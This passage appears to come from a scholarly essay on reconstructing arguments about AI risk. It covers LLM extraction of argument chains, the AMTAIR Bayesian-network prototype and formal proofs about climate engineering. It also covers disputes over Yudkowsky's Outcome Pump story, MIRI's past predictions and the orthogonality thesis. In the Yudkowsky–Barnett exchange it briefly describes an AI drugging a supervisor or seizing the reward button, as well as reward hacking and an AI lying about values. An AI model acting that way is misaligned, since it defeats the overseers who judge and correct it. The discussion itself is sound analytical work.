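Truong and colleagues comment that the two men do not disagree about values, because both treat human extinction as unacceptable. Both surely do, but neither chain contains an evaluative premise, and the two may still disagree about how much risk of extinction is acceptable. Nobody can guarantee that a turbojet will never fail, and people fly anyway. Yampolskiy's argument that permanent safety can't be guaranteed is a reason not to build superintelligence only if we should insist on a guarantee, or something close to one. Whether we should is partly a question of values, and it affects one of the study's main findings. The first version concluded that disagreements about existential risk and employment involve no significant disagreement on moral values. If people often leave evaluative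 premises unstated, that finding depends heavily on the models supplying the right ones.

### Agreement, validity and assent

Truong and colleagues first checked their results by measuring how often the models agreed. For arguments about existential risk, all three models agreed in 86.4% of pairs on whether the two conclusions conflicted. At the next step, DeepSeek and Claude both found the conflict in 74.2% of cases, but traced it to exactly the same premises in only 59.9%.

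They also asked two doctoral students to extract arguments from 30 of the summaries and then judge what the models had extracted from the same summaries. In the first round, which used output from November 2025, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains. After changes to the system, they accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation, and neither found any invented content. The second result is impressive, but both rounds used the same 30 summaries, so if the first round influenced the changes, the second was not an independent test. The students compared the chains with the summaries, not with the transcripts, and only GPT-4.1 had compared the summaries with what the guests said.

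Readers can also agree on what a speaker claimed but differ on what the speaker was arguing for. The AI researcher Andrew Ng claimed that AI and the internet would increase inequality. One student had listed this claim as a conclusion, while the models had made it a premise for a different conclusion, that debates about alignment are a distraction. The student thought this was a reasonable difference that two human readers might also have.

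A reconstruction can be invalid even if several readers agree on it. Yampolskiy's chain has one implicit premise, that nobody has ever created complex software and kept it free of bugs indefinitely. Readers would probably agree that his argument relies on something like this, and he would probably accept the premise. But the argument would still be invalid, because something that nobody has ever done may still be possible. The conclusion needs the stronger premise that nobody *could* do it. The procedure doesn't test for validity. A program checks that every premise is properly connected to a conclusion, but the symbol for "leads to" doesn't have to mean logical entailment, and the symbol that combines two premises can mean either that both are needed or that one is enough.

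An argument can also be valid for the uninteresting reason that a premise restates part of the conclusion. The investor Marc Andreessen's chain concludes that arguments for existential risk are unfounded speculation and not a legitimate scientific concern, and its last implicit premise is that they are unfounded speculation. This premise is an intermediate step that follows from his earlier premises, but the models recorded it as something he had left unstated. The proportion of implicit premises therefore depends partly on how many intermediate steps the models write down.

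The study doesn't include the third check, whether the speaker would accept the premise. This check matters most when a disagreement depends on supplied premises. In three of the four root divergences that the models found between Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio on employment, Dalio's side is a premise he did not state. One of these premises is that automation's effects on inequality will not be resolved without deliberate policy. It fits his stated view that automation is an emergency requiring a serious plan, so he might well accept it, but only he can confirm this. Truong and colleagues say that they describe expressed opinions and not everything a speaker thinks. This limit is sensible, but implicit premises are by definition unexpressed.

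One wrongly supplied premise in a chain could also appear in about a hundred comparisons, because the study's 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk come from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. Truong and colleagues use a statistical method that accounts for this overlap when estimating uncertainty, but it can't correct a premise that the speaker would reject.

### From a paragraph to a network

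Carlsmith's six premises and the MTAIR project's much larger map were made by hand. Valentin Meyer's *AMTAIR* (Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling) is a prototype that uses language models to turn a text into a Bayesian network, first extracting the structure of the argument and then adding probabilities.

One of Meyer's examples is a three-sentence passage. It begins by claiming that artificial general intelligence will *likely* lead to rapid self-improvement. This *could* result in systems that pursue instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. The passage ends: "Without solved alignment, such power-seeking behavior poses existential risks to humanity." The first stage turns this into a chain:

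AGI development → intelligence explosion → power-seeking → existential risk

The output uses a version of ArgDown, a notation for argument maps, in which each arrow means that one thing causes another. The map omits "likely" and "could", which the second stage is meant to replace with numbers. It also omits the condition about alignment, which should be another node with an arrow to existential risk.

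In the second stage, a model answers a list of questions about the probability of each node. The example gives existential risk a probability of 0.65 if there is power-seeking, 0.001 if there is none, and 0.10 overall. None of these numbers is in the passage. Together they also imply a probability p for power-seeking:

0.65p + 0.001(1 − p) = 0.10, so p ≈ 0.15.

The passage's author might not accept that power-seeking is so unlikely. The missing node also makes the 0.65 ambiguous. If solving alignment removes the danger completely, the figure could mean that catastrophe is certain without a solution and there is a 35% chance of finding one, or that catastrophe has a 65% chance without a solution and nobody will find one. These views have very different implications for alignment research.

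The instructions to the models help explain where the probabilities come from. In the first stage, the model is told to reveal the author's own causal model, not to improve it. In the second, it is told to "estimate" probabilities, with no mention of the author. The printed template has places for the questions and the map but not for the original text. A model that follows it literally will give its own estimates of the probabilities in the author's argument.

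Meyer also applied the system to Carlsmith's report. The resulting network has 23 nodes and 29 arrows, and required answers to more than 100 questions about probability. Meyer says that the model used Carlsmith's own estimates where it could and inferred reasonable values elsewhere. Even Carlsmith's own estimates can be misapplied. The network gives the permanent disempowerment of humanity a probability of 0.208. It gives catastrophe a probability of 0.95 if disempowerment happens, zero if it doesn't, and 0.05 overall. These figures are inconsistent, since 0.95 · 0.208 is about 0.20. The model seems to have taken 0.208 from the wrong place in Carlsmith's calculation, because it is his probability that the first three of his six premises are all true. His probability for the first five, which include disempowerment, is 0.054, and 0.95 · 0.054 is about 0.05.

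A similar error occurred in a simple test example about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. The conditional probabilities imply that the sprinkler is on 32.2% of the time, but the table gives 44.8% and lists 32.2% as the probability that the grass is wet. The system apparently swapped the two results. The probabilities of "true" and "false" still add up to 1, so checking their sum would not reveal the error.

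Meyer does not claim to have shown that the extraction is accurate. On the step that turns words such as "likely" into numbers, *AMTAIR* says that "comprehensive validation remains future work", and it describes the performance expected from the design instead of reporting measurements. Meyer also warns that two runs on the same text may produce different structures. The two stages help here because a person can check the map before numbers are added and make its mistakes harder to see. In the passage above, a reader who knew the text could have restored the condition about alignment in about a minute.

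When a text doesn't specify a probability, the system can supply one using the principle of maximum entropy, which means assuming as little as possible. Meyer calls the results conservative. But the principle assigns 50% to a yes-or-no claim when nothing else is known about it, and Soares had warned that such middling figures can determine the answer when they are multiplied in a long chain.

### A proof assistant on climate engineering

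Fuenmayor and Benzmüller leave the extraction to people and use a machine to test the result. They worked from Betz and Cacean's 2012 study of the debate about climate engineering, which is large-scale intervention in the climate to counter global warming. Betz and Cacean had already summarized the arguments and mapped how they support or attack each other. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller translated some of these arguments by hand into the language of Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof.

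The simplest argument is that climate engineering is morally wrong and therefore undesirable. Let W stand for "climate engineering is wrong" and U for "climate engineering is undesirable". U does not follow from W alone, because W could be true and U false. Isabelle can prove the conclusion once the implicit premise W → U is added, which says that if climate engineering is wrong, it is undesirable.

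Adding premises can also make an argument valid by making its premises contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. To guard against this, they use the model finder Nitpick to look for a situation, or *model*, in which a given formula is true. These premises are consistent because they have a model, in which W and U are both true.

The test they print is slightly too weak, however. It asks Nitpick for a model of the whole implication:

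(W ∧ (W → U)) → U.

An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so Nitpick could satisfy this formula by making W false, which would not show that the premises can be true together. Even the contradictory premises W and ¬W would pass such a test. The right test is to look for a model of W ∧ (W → U). Such a model exists, so the conclusion that the premises are consistent is correct.

Sometimes the missing premise is a principle of logic. The premises of another argument are that our institutions may turn out to be unable to control risky technologies over long periods, and that if they are unable to, a catastrophe is possible. Nitpick found a counterexample to the conclusion that a catastrophe is possible, because the premises establish only that it is possible that a catastrophe is possible. The proof succeeds once Fuenmayor and Benzmüller add the principle that whatever is possibly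 possible is possible. Most opponents of climate engineering have probably never considered this principle, so it is hard to say whether they accept it.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller write that thinking of plausible missing premises is still a task for humans, and one of their own choices affects who wins the debate. The argument is that climate engineering is wrong as long as we can't reliably predict its side effects. They reconstruct it like this:

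1. Every act of climate engineering has unpredictable side effects.
2. Every intervention with unpredictable side effects is wrong. (implicit)
3. Therefore, every act of climate engineering is wrong.

Defenders of climate engineering reply that *all* interventions, including mitigation such as cutting emissions, have unpredictable side effects. If we add that mitigation is not wrong, Isabelle proves that the reply contradicts premise 2. But the critics never stated premise 2. They might have meant only that an intervention is wrong if its unpredictable side effects could be catastrophic. Their argument is still valid with that premise and a first premise adjusted to match. The defenders would then have to show that cutting emissions could have catastrophic side effects too.

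## When the author objects to the reconstruction

Only the critics of climate engineering could say which premise they had in mind. Most people who have made arguments about AI risk are still alive and active online, and some of them object when a reader supplies the wrong premise. Yudkowsky objects often, and the longest of these disputes is about a story he published in 2007.

### The Outcome Pump

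In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines that your mother is trapped in a burning building and you can't reach her. You have an Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. It doesn't understand English, so you hold up a photograph to pick out your mother's body and set the device to make a reset less likely the farther she is from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The device has an Emergency Regret Button, but it makes any future in which you press that button extremely improbable, so a burning beam crushes you before you can.

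You could forbid explosions, but then your mother might fall from a window and break her neck. You also want her healthy and free of trauma, and you might accept the death of the family dog but not of a neighbour. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He adds that a finite description could capture every judgment you would make, but that it would be long.

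The device follows a simple rule. If P(o) is the ordinary probability of an outcome o, and r(o) is the probability of a reset when o occurs, the pump changes the probability to

P′(o) = P(o)(1 − r(o)) / Σₓ P(x)(1 − r(x)).

In the story's example, a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails makes a fair coin favour tails by 99 to 1.

One commenter objected to the claim that no wish is safe, arguing that only wishes for very improbable outcomes are dangerous. Readers can use the rule to check the claim without knowing what Yudkowsky meant by the story. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that someone will carry your mother 100 metres away within twenty minutes and a one-in-a-million chance that an explosion will throw her that far. If you set the reset probability to zero for both outcomes and to 0.999 for everything else, the pump gets her carried to safety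 about 99% of the time. The wish in the story is worse because it keeps rewarding extra distance, which can make an explosion the favoured outcome. So the objection counts against the general claim but not against the example.

### A division that came later

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which divides alignment into two problems. *Outer alignment* means specifying an objective that matches what the designers want. *Inner alignment* means getting the trained system to adopt that objective. Reward hacking is usually a failure of outer alignment, because the reward misses something the designers want. Goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal from correct feedback, is a failure of inner alignment.

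The Outcome Pump does exactly what its user specifies, so the story looks like a case of the outer problem. Matthew Barnett read it this way in a comment responding to a preface that Yudkowsky added to the story in May 2024. In the preface, Yudkowsky says people were misrepresenting the story as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He calls that obviously false and writes that the example is "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". He says the story is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters to a larger argument because it affects how much developers would have to get a superintelligence to *want*.

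Barnett answered that he had never attributed the false view to MIRI. He accepted the story as a parable but disputed people's use of it as a reason to think that specifying what we want is very hard. He thought large language models had made this easier. Yudkowsky replied that the distinction between outer and inner alignment was "both ahistorical and unYudkowskian", because somebody else invented it years after he wrote the story. He had sometimes used the terms where they seemed to fit, but did not think they divided the problem cleanly. Barnett said he was using "outer alignment" only as a label for something the story plainly describes.

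Earlier retellings also treated the story as being about giving goals to machines, though without Barnett's terminology. *Value is complex and fragile* (2012), a chapter of an online book by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the organization now called MIRI, retells it to correct people who picture an advanced AI as a super-butler, and calls an Outcome Pump the more accurate picture. Rational Animations' *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023), an animated version, uses the story to illustrate why specifying our values to a powerful optimizer is so hard.

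Yudkowsky did the same in 2007. When a reader objected that engineers would make such a device safe as they developed it, he replied in a comment that a wish made on a powerful enough Outcome Pump could create more powerful ones, and that trial and error could not control the resulting explosion of optimization power. His essay of 25 November 2007 links to the story where it describes people who make wishes to "the genie of an imagined AI". The preface therefore describes the story's literal content correctly but misleads readers about its purpose.

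The charge of anachronism is stronger. A later term can correctly describe an earlier event. A historian may say that bacteria caused a medieval plague, but not that medieval doctors were trying to kill bacteria. Barnett's label is likewise acceptable if it means only that the Outcome Pump's user specified the wrong goal. But "outer alignment" also suggests that the rest of the problem is "inner", and that a good specification would complete one of two separate jobs. Yudkowsky rejects this division, so when the label implies it, Barnett is doing more than redescribing the story.

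### Complex relative to what?

The *algorithmic complexity* of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Let K(V) be the complexity of a person's values V, and K(V | M) the length of the shortest program that produces V using a language model M. K(V) may be enormous even if K(V | M) is small, because a model that has learned a lot about people may need only a short instruction to judge outcomes much as they would. Neither Yudkowsky nor Barnett uses this notation, but it shows how both can be right, since the story is about K(V) and Barnett's evidence from language models is about K(V | M). Another commenter made the related objection that complexity depends on the starting assumptions used to measure it, and that nobody would choose those of an English-speaking evil genie.

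Yudkowsky and Barnett then disagreed about whether a small K(V | M) would help. Yudkowsky wrote that a perfect black-box function for evaluating outcomes might simplify some approaches, but wouldn't change the complexity of what has to get inside the AI. Barnett thought it would make the problem easier, because developers could connect the function to the AI directly and would only have to make the AI care about its output, rather than about something complex. Yudkowsky objected that the function has to take some physical form. If it is a person pressing a button, an AI may find that drugging the person, or building a robot to seize the button, works just as well. Barnett expected supervisors to stay in control, partly because judging an answer tends to be easier than producing one. This disagreement was about AI safety and didn't depend on what the story meant.

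A third participant tried to help by writing down two arguments that use the complexity of value differently. Shortened, the first is:

1. Human values are complex.
2. We do not know how to steer an AI's values toward anything specific.
3. Without such steering, an AI is less likely to end up with complex values than with simple ones.
4. Therefore, an AI is unlikely to have human values.

The second, offered as a guess at what Barnett had in mind, is:

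1. Human values are complex.
2. The more complex our values are, the harder it is to point an AI at them.
3. Therefore, it is hard to make an AI pursue human values.

Barnett's evidence counts against line 2 of the second argument, which the first argument doesn't contain. But someone else replied that the first argument hardly depends on complexity. If it takes N bits to specify a goal, a random string of that length specifies it with probability 2⁻ᴺ. For a 30-bit goal, that is less than one in a billion, so an unsteered AI would almost certainly miss even a simple goal.

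The same commenter suggested a repair, in which developers have some control but not enough. Suppose they can fix 30 bits and chance settles the rest. They will always hit a 30-bit goal but will hit a 40-bit goal only once in 1,024 attempts, so complexity now matters. The repaired argument still assumes that whatever developers can't control is random, which also caused trouble for Erhardt. Nobody in the exchange established that Yudkowsky had this argument in mind in 2007, but it is clearer than anything in the story, and readers can assess it regardless.

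### What MIRI had predicted

Barnett's comments continued a dispute he had begun a year earlier. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) starts with what he calls a rough caricature of the debate. In it, critics say that Yudkowsky expected AI to have trouble understanding common sense, and that GPT-4 proves him wrong. MIRI's staff reply that the difficulty was always in making an AI *care* about human values. Barnett agrees that MIRI's staff never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

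He argues that they also expected trouble with a third task, *value identification*, which means obtaining a function that people can consult to find out how good any outcome is. A system that merely understands our values doesn't provide one, because it might lie or say nothing. GPT-4, released that year, would openly tell users which outcomes were good or bad, and Barnett thought it was approaching the reliability of an average person. He concluded that MIRI's staff should probably think alignment easier than they once had. His evidence includes these texts:

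- In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky asks why we should expect alignment to be hard and tells a fable about programmers who give an AI the wrong utility function.
- A 2016 paper by Soares says that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human would be "no easy task".
- In a 2017 talk, Soares uses the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He says the critical work lies both in designing a process that learns the right objective and in connecting the system to that objective.
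- Arbital's page on value identification calls the complexity of value a central difficulty that its writers foresee.

MIRI's defenders can appeal to other texts, several of which Barnett himself quotes. In its 2017 technical agenda, MIRI points out that people understand what natural selection "intended" sex for and use contraceptives anyway. It infers that a system must be built to pursue its designers' goals, not just to work them out. MIRI calls it implausible to write those goals out by hand, but suggests that a machine could learn them from data. Soares wrote that, as he had long said, most of the problem is pointing powerful cognition at anything at all, not choosing the target.

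Both sides also say Bensinger's essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* supports them. The title seems to support MIRI's account. Barnett replies that the genie in the essay cares very much about the utility function its programmers wrote, but not about what they meant by it. He reads the essay as a warning about bad specifications.

Soares replied to Barnett that he could only half-see why GPT's skill with ethical questions should matter, unless he had once argued that getting an AI to understand ethics was a hard part of the problem. He and Barnett agreed that he hadn't. Soares tried to imagine the past self that Barnett described, who would have expected an AI to struggle with a question about how to get a woman in labour to hospital in a car with a flat tyre. Another reply was that human-level judgment may not be good enough, because a system that optimizes more strongly needs a more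 exact objective. Barnett had anticipated this and thought it set a higher standard than MIRI's own writings, since the story of the burning building only requires the judgments that "you would make".

In a passage that Barnett quotes, Bensinger had already conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not predict that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people at general science, and that this changed some of their models. In 2010 Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. One commenter summed up the older view as being that only a superintelligence could extract human values into a usable form, and that it would kill us before we could use them.

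The texts support Barnett's claim that MIRI treated specification as a difficulty of its own, and the 2017 talk is very hard to read any other way. The texts also show that making a system care was part of the problem all along, so the staff did not invent that position after GPT-4 appeared. But Barnett's conclusion about how far they should update depends on how much of the total difficulty came from specification, which nobody wrote down at the time. If it was a tenth, solving it should hardly have changed anyone's forecast, and if it was half, the staff should have become a good deal more optimistic.

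### A request to reporters

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo began a long written conversation about how hard alignment is. Ngo was the more optimistic of the two. Some attempts to summarize the conversation went wrong, and in November Yudkowsky added a preface asking people not to write that his "MAIN idea" or "KEY POINT" was this or that. He wanted them to write "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is", and to say that he sketched a hypothetical in a conversation in September 2021 instead of writing "Eliezer's main scenario".

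He explained that what he says depends heavily on what the other person finds hard to accept. In earlier years that was often the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence or the possibility of superintelligence, but by 2021 it was usually something else. He also said that the revised sentences report what the writer observed, while the originals are often mistaken inferences about his state of mind. He warned readers not to assume that this was his one big reason for asking.

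An exchange from the conversation shows the kind of misreading the request is meant to prevent. Ngo suggested that people might build AI systems that understand the world much better than humans but are much less inclined to pursue goals. Yudkowsky replied that it is very hard to build a system that can drive red cars but is nowhere near being able to drive blue ones. A little later, he agreed that if proving one theorem slightly beyond human reach would save the world, a shallow system that had memorized a great many patterns might manage it. He was answering two different questions, but a reporter who took his main argument to be that useful abilities always bring dangerous ones with them would think he had contradicted himself.

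Reporters who did nothing beyond following his rule couldn't reconstruct an argument from the conversation, because a reconstruction has to identify the claims on which the conclusion depends. But a writer can identify those claims without saying which premise matters most to Yudkowsky, because dependence is a property of the argument. For example, a writer can say "this conclusion requires the premise that goal-directedness comes with general problem-solving ability" and check it by looking for a case in which the premise is false and the conclusion still true. Chalmers could have presented a central chain of reasoning in this way, as long as he didn't call it Yudkowsky's central chain of reasoning.

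Yudkowsky was less cautious about Ngo's state of mind. Early on, he described his "model of the Other Person", who thinks alignment is fairly easy because they underestimate how hard some step in their favourite method is. Ngo answered that he had no particular method in mind and was uncertain across a broad range of possibilities. Yudkowsky had at least labelled his inference as a model, and Ngo was there to correct it.

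### Could you pass as someone who believes it?

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the *ideological Turing test* to check whether people understand their opponents. It adapts Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that a machine could show intelligence by passing as human in a written conversation. In Caplan's test, a libertarian like himself answers questions alongside several real liberals, and liberal readers try to pick out the impostor. Someone who regularly escapes detection can state the view in a way that its holders accept as theirs.

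This is a test of emic charity in Stevens's sense, and it detects when an interpreter has replaced an author's premises with more congenial ones. Passing it doesn't show that the view is true, and it isn't a reliable test of a reconstruction either, because an impostor can pass by repeating familiar phrases in the right tone. An accurate interpreter can also fail. If an argument depends on a premise that its supporters have never noticed, someone who states the premise may sound like an outsider.

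Two writers who know Yudkowsky's work well have described views close to his, while saying that they were not taking this test. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, looks for the smallest change to his own beliefs that would make them match Yudkowsky's. His best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, roughly the idea that very different minds will form many of the same concepts. If an AI's internal concepts are alien, nobody can faithfully translate "obey this instruction" or "keep humans alive" into them. Wentworth writes that he would find a 99% probability of doom reasonable in such a world.

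Yudkowsky corrected Wentworth in the comments. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects its concepts about action to differ more from ours, and concepts that depend on a mind's own workings to differ most. For example, "easy to understand" may mean nothing to a system that has no equivalent of effort. He puts human values in this last group. But he guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether current methods can point an AI in *any* chosen direction, even one that translates well. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed there, since he didn't expect current methods to do that either.

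So Yudkowsky had the authority to correct the description of his own view, but not the description of where he and Wentworth disagreed, because that depends on both men's beliefs. His guess about Wentworth was as much an interpretation as Wentworth's guess about him. It also seems to have been wrong, at least if we trust Wentworth's account of himself.

### Taylor's nearby argument

In *A case for AI alignment being difficult* (2023), Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, explains in her own terms a model of the problem that she says she learned mainly from Yudkowsky and, to a lesser extent, from Christiano. She doesn't claim to report Yudkowsky's argument, but tries to find a position close enough to his that people can discuss both in the same language. She thinks she would do well on an ideological Turing test for his views on the difficulty of alignment, though not for his views on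 when AGI will arrive. Bensinger's disclaimer separated his premises from what his colleagues had endorsed, and Taylor also says where she departs from Yudkowsky.

She adopts several assumptions openly to make the argument more definite:

- The human brain contains one or more systems that approximately maximize expected utility, and human values are what those systems want.
- These values depend substantially on human evolutionary history, so an AI would not arrive at them by default.
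- Alignment with human values is the right standard for judging an AI's goals. She sets aside standards that moral philosophy might supply.

She also drops or weakens parts of the position she started from. She makes no claim about timelines, and doesn't think current language models, or foreseeable larger versions of them, are the highly capable AGI her argument is about. Systems that learn to predict the next word seem to her more like tools than agents with long-term plans. She calls some of her steps speculative, where Bensinger had written "as a strong default". She sees possible ways forward, such as enhancing human intelligence.

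Taylor's clearest disagreement is about the fragility of value. She thinks boredom, Yudkowsky's best-known example, is a poor one because the dislike of boredom mostly serves other values. She prefers the example of avoiding pain, since some people feel pain without minding it. More importantly, she expects human values to overlap, much as a trained neural network can still work after losing some neurons. She therefore rejects the fragility thesis "as stated by Yudkowsky".

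Her definition of alignment makes it possible to see what depends on this. She measures how well a utility function U matches human values V by asking how good the best world according to U would be for us:

alignment of U = V(w*), where w* is the world that U ranks highest.

As an invented example, suppose there are 9 units of resources to divide among three things people value, a, b and c, and an AI's utility function is ab, which omits c. The AI chooses 4.5, 4.5 and 0. If human values have the form abc, this is a catastrophe, worth 0 out of a possible 27. If they have the form √a + √b + √c, so that more of one thing partly makes up for less of another, the loss is moderate, since the result is worth 4.24 out of a possible 5.20, or about 82%. Taylor's redundancy resembles the second case, so her argument for difficulty has to rely more on other premises.

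One of these is about *indexical* values, which refer to the person who has them. For example, Alice wants food in her own stomach. If Bob copies this goal directly, he will fill his own stomach, so to help her he has to translate it into a goal about Alice's stomach. An AI would have to do the same for every such value, and Taylor thinks nobody has worked out how to do this in general. She compares the general method we need to the theory of relativity, which translates measurements between different points of view.

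The first long comment on Taylor's essay objected that it assumes an AGI would have trouble understanding human values, when language models already understand them well. Yudkowsky complains about almost exactly this reading of his own work. Taylor replied that she was defining values as what the optimizers in the brain want, which can differ from what people say, and that the difficulty lies in specifying such a goal for an AI that may already know it. She could answer at once because the definition was her own, and nobody had to search essays from 2007 to find out what she meant. Rejecting her assumption that the brain contains utility maximizers also does not refute Yudkowsky.

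### A view that nobody admits to holding

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues that among agents that have to survive and compete, goals that favour greater intelligence have a systematic advantage over goals that don't. It disputes the idea that we should expect a self-improving intelligence to remain bound to some thin goal that emerged in its training, such as making paperclips. Several commenters asked who believes this. One wrote that the difficulty of keeping any goal stable while a mind changes its concepts is "basically the core" of the orthodox case that alignment is hard.

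They also objected to the label. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* defines the strong form as the claim that building an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. This is a claim about what someone could design, so facts about which agents win a competition don't refute it. Similarly, a three-wheeled car may be easy to build even if nearly all buyers want four wheels.

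However, the denial was not complete. In one reply, the essay's author restated the opposing view as the claim that there is a significant risk that an agent will reach superintelligence and continue to pursue a worthless goal. The commenter who had asked where these believers were answered, "I endorse this statement." Another commenter noticed that the essay switches between what we should expect and what can happen. Hardly anyone in the discussion argued that we should expect such an agent, but at least one person held that there could be one. The essay's argument about selection would have to be very strong to refute that possibility, because an advantage for some goals doesn't make all the others negligible.

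The author also reported an informal poll about what the orthogonality thesis implies, in which 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and final goals have no relationship, or an extremely weak one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* had already identified this as the least defensible of the claims that share the name. The sample is small, and respondents were saying what the thesis implies, not whether they believed it. Still, the poll suggests that the essay attacks a common misunderstanding. That would be worthwhile if the essay attributed the view to confused readers. A composite argument has the same problem when its critic presents it as somebody's considered position.

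### How much authority does an author have?

In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), the historian Quentin Skinner argued that we can't say someone meant something they could never be brought to accept as a correct description of what they meant. One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer whom some scholars credited with a view on the separation of powers. Marsilius had made fairly ordinary Aristotelian remarks about rulers and legislators, and that doctrine took shape long after his death. Skinner allowed that an observer may explain a person's behaviour better than the person can, but the explanation can't use classifications that were unavailable to that person.

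Under Skinner's rule, Barnett can say that Yudkowsky was writing in 2007 about the difficulty of specifying a goal, since the story describes a user who defines a function and gets it wrong, but not that he was writing about outer alignment. Yudkowsky's objection today doesn't settle the matter either, because the test is what he could have accepted at the time as an account of what he was doing. His comments from November 2007 are better evidence of that than a preface he wrote in 2024, during a dispute about whether his predictions had failed, since memory is unreliable and authors have an interest in having been right.

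Roland Barthes took nearly the opposite view in *The Death of the Author* (1967). He held that a text's unity lies in its reader rather than its origin, and that tying a text to its author limits what it can mean. This fits the Outcome Pump fairly well. Many readers came to treat it as a story about AI and badly specified goals, and they are free to do so. But Barthes's approach can't support claims about what MIRI predicted. If a text is separated from its author, nobody has to answer for its predictions, so a critic who wants to hold MIRI to its record has to consider what its staff meant.

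Richard Rorty's distinction fits these disputes better. In *The Historiography of Philosophy: Four Genres* (1984), he separates *historical reconstruction*, which describes past thinkers in terms they would have accepted, from *rational reconstruction*, which treats them as partners in a present-day discussion and lets them benefit from what we have learned since. He thought we should do both, but separately. Taylor's essay is explicitly a rational reconstruction. Barnett's 2023 post is mostly historical reconstruction, but his later comments use the term "outer alignment", which belongs to rational reconstruction. This is partly why he and Yudkowsky each thought the other was missing the point. Rorty was mainly concerned with dead philosophers. A living author can join the discussion, but then contributes new arguments as well as evidence about the old ones.

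An author's intention determines whether we can attribute an argument to them, and it can determine which of two premises an ambiguous sentence expresses. Christiano's example of apples and oranges clarified his definition of alignment in this way. Once the premises are stated, the author's intention doesn't affect whether they are true or whether the conclusion follows. For example, the calculation about the 30-bit goal is correct whether or not Yudkowsky thought of it.

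An author's intention does affect the merits indirectly when people rely on the author's judgment. Many readers who can't assess the case for ruin themselves believe it partly because they trust Yudkowsky or Soares, and a failed prediction gives these readers a reason to trust him less. If they misattribute the prediction, they will adjust that trust by the wrong amount. Barnett says at the end of his post that what MIRI's arguments are now matters far more than whether they were mistaken ten years ago. What MIRI's staff believed in 2016 and 2017 affects whether they should have changed their minds after GPT-4, but not whether a company can safely let a language model judge the outcomes of another system's plans.
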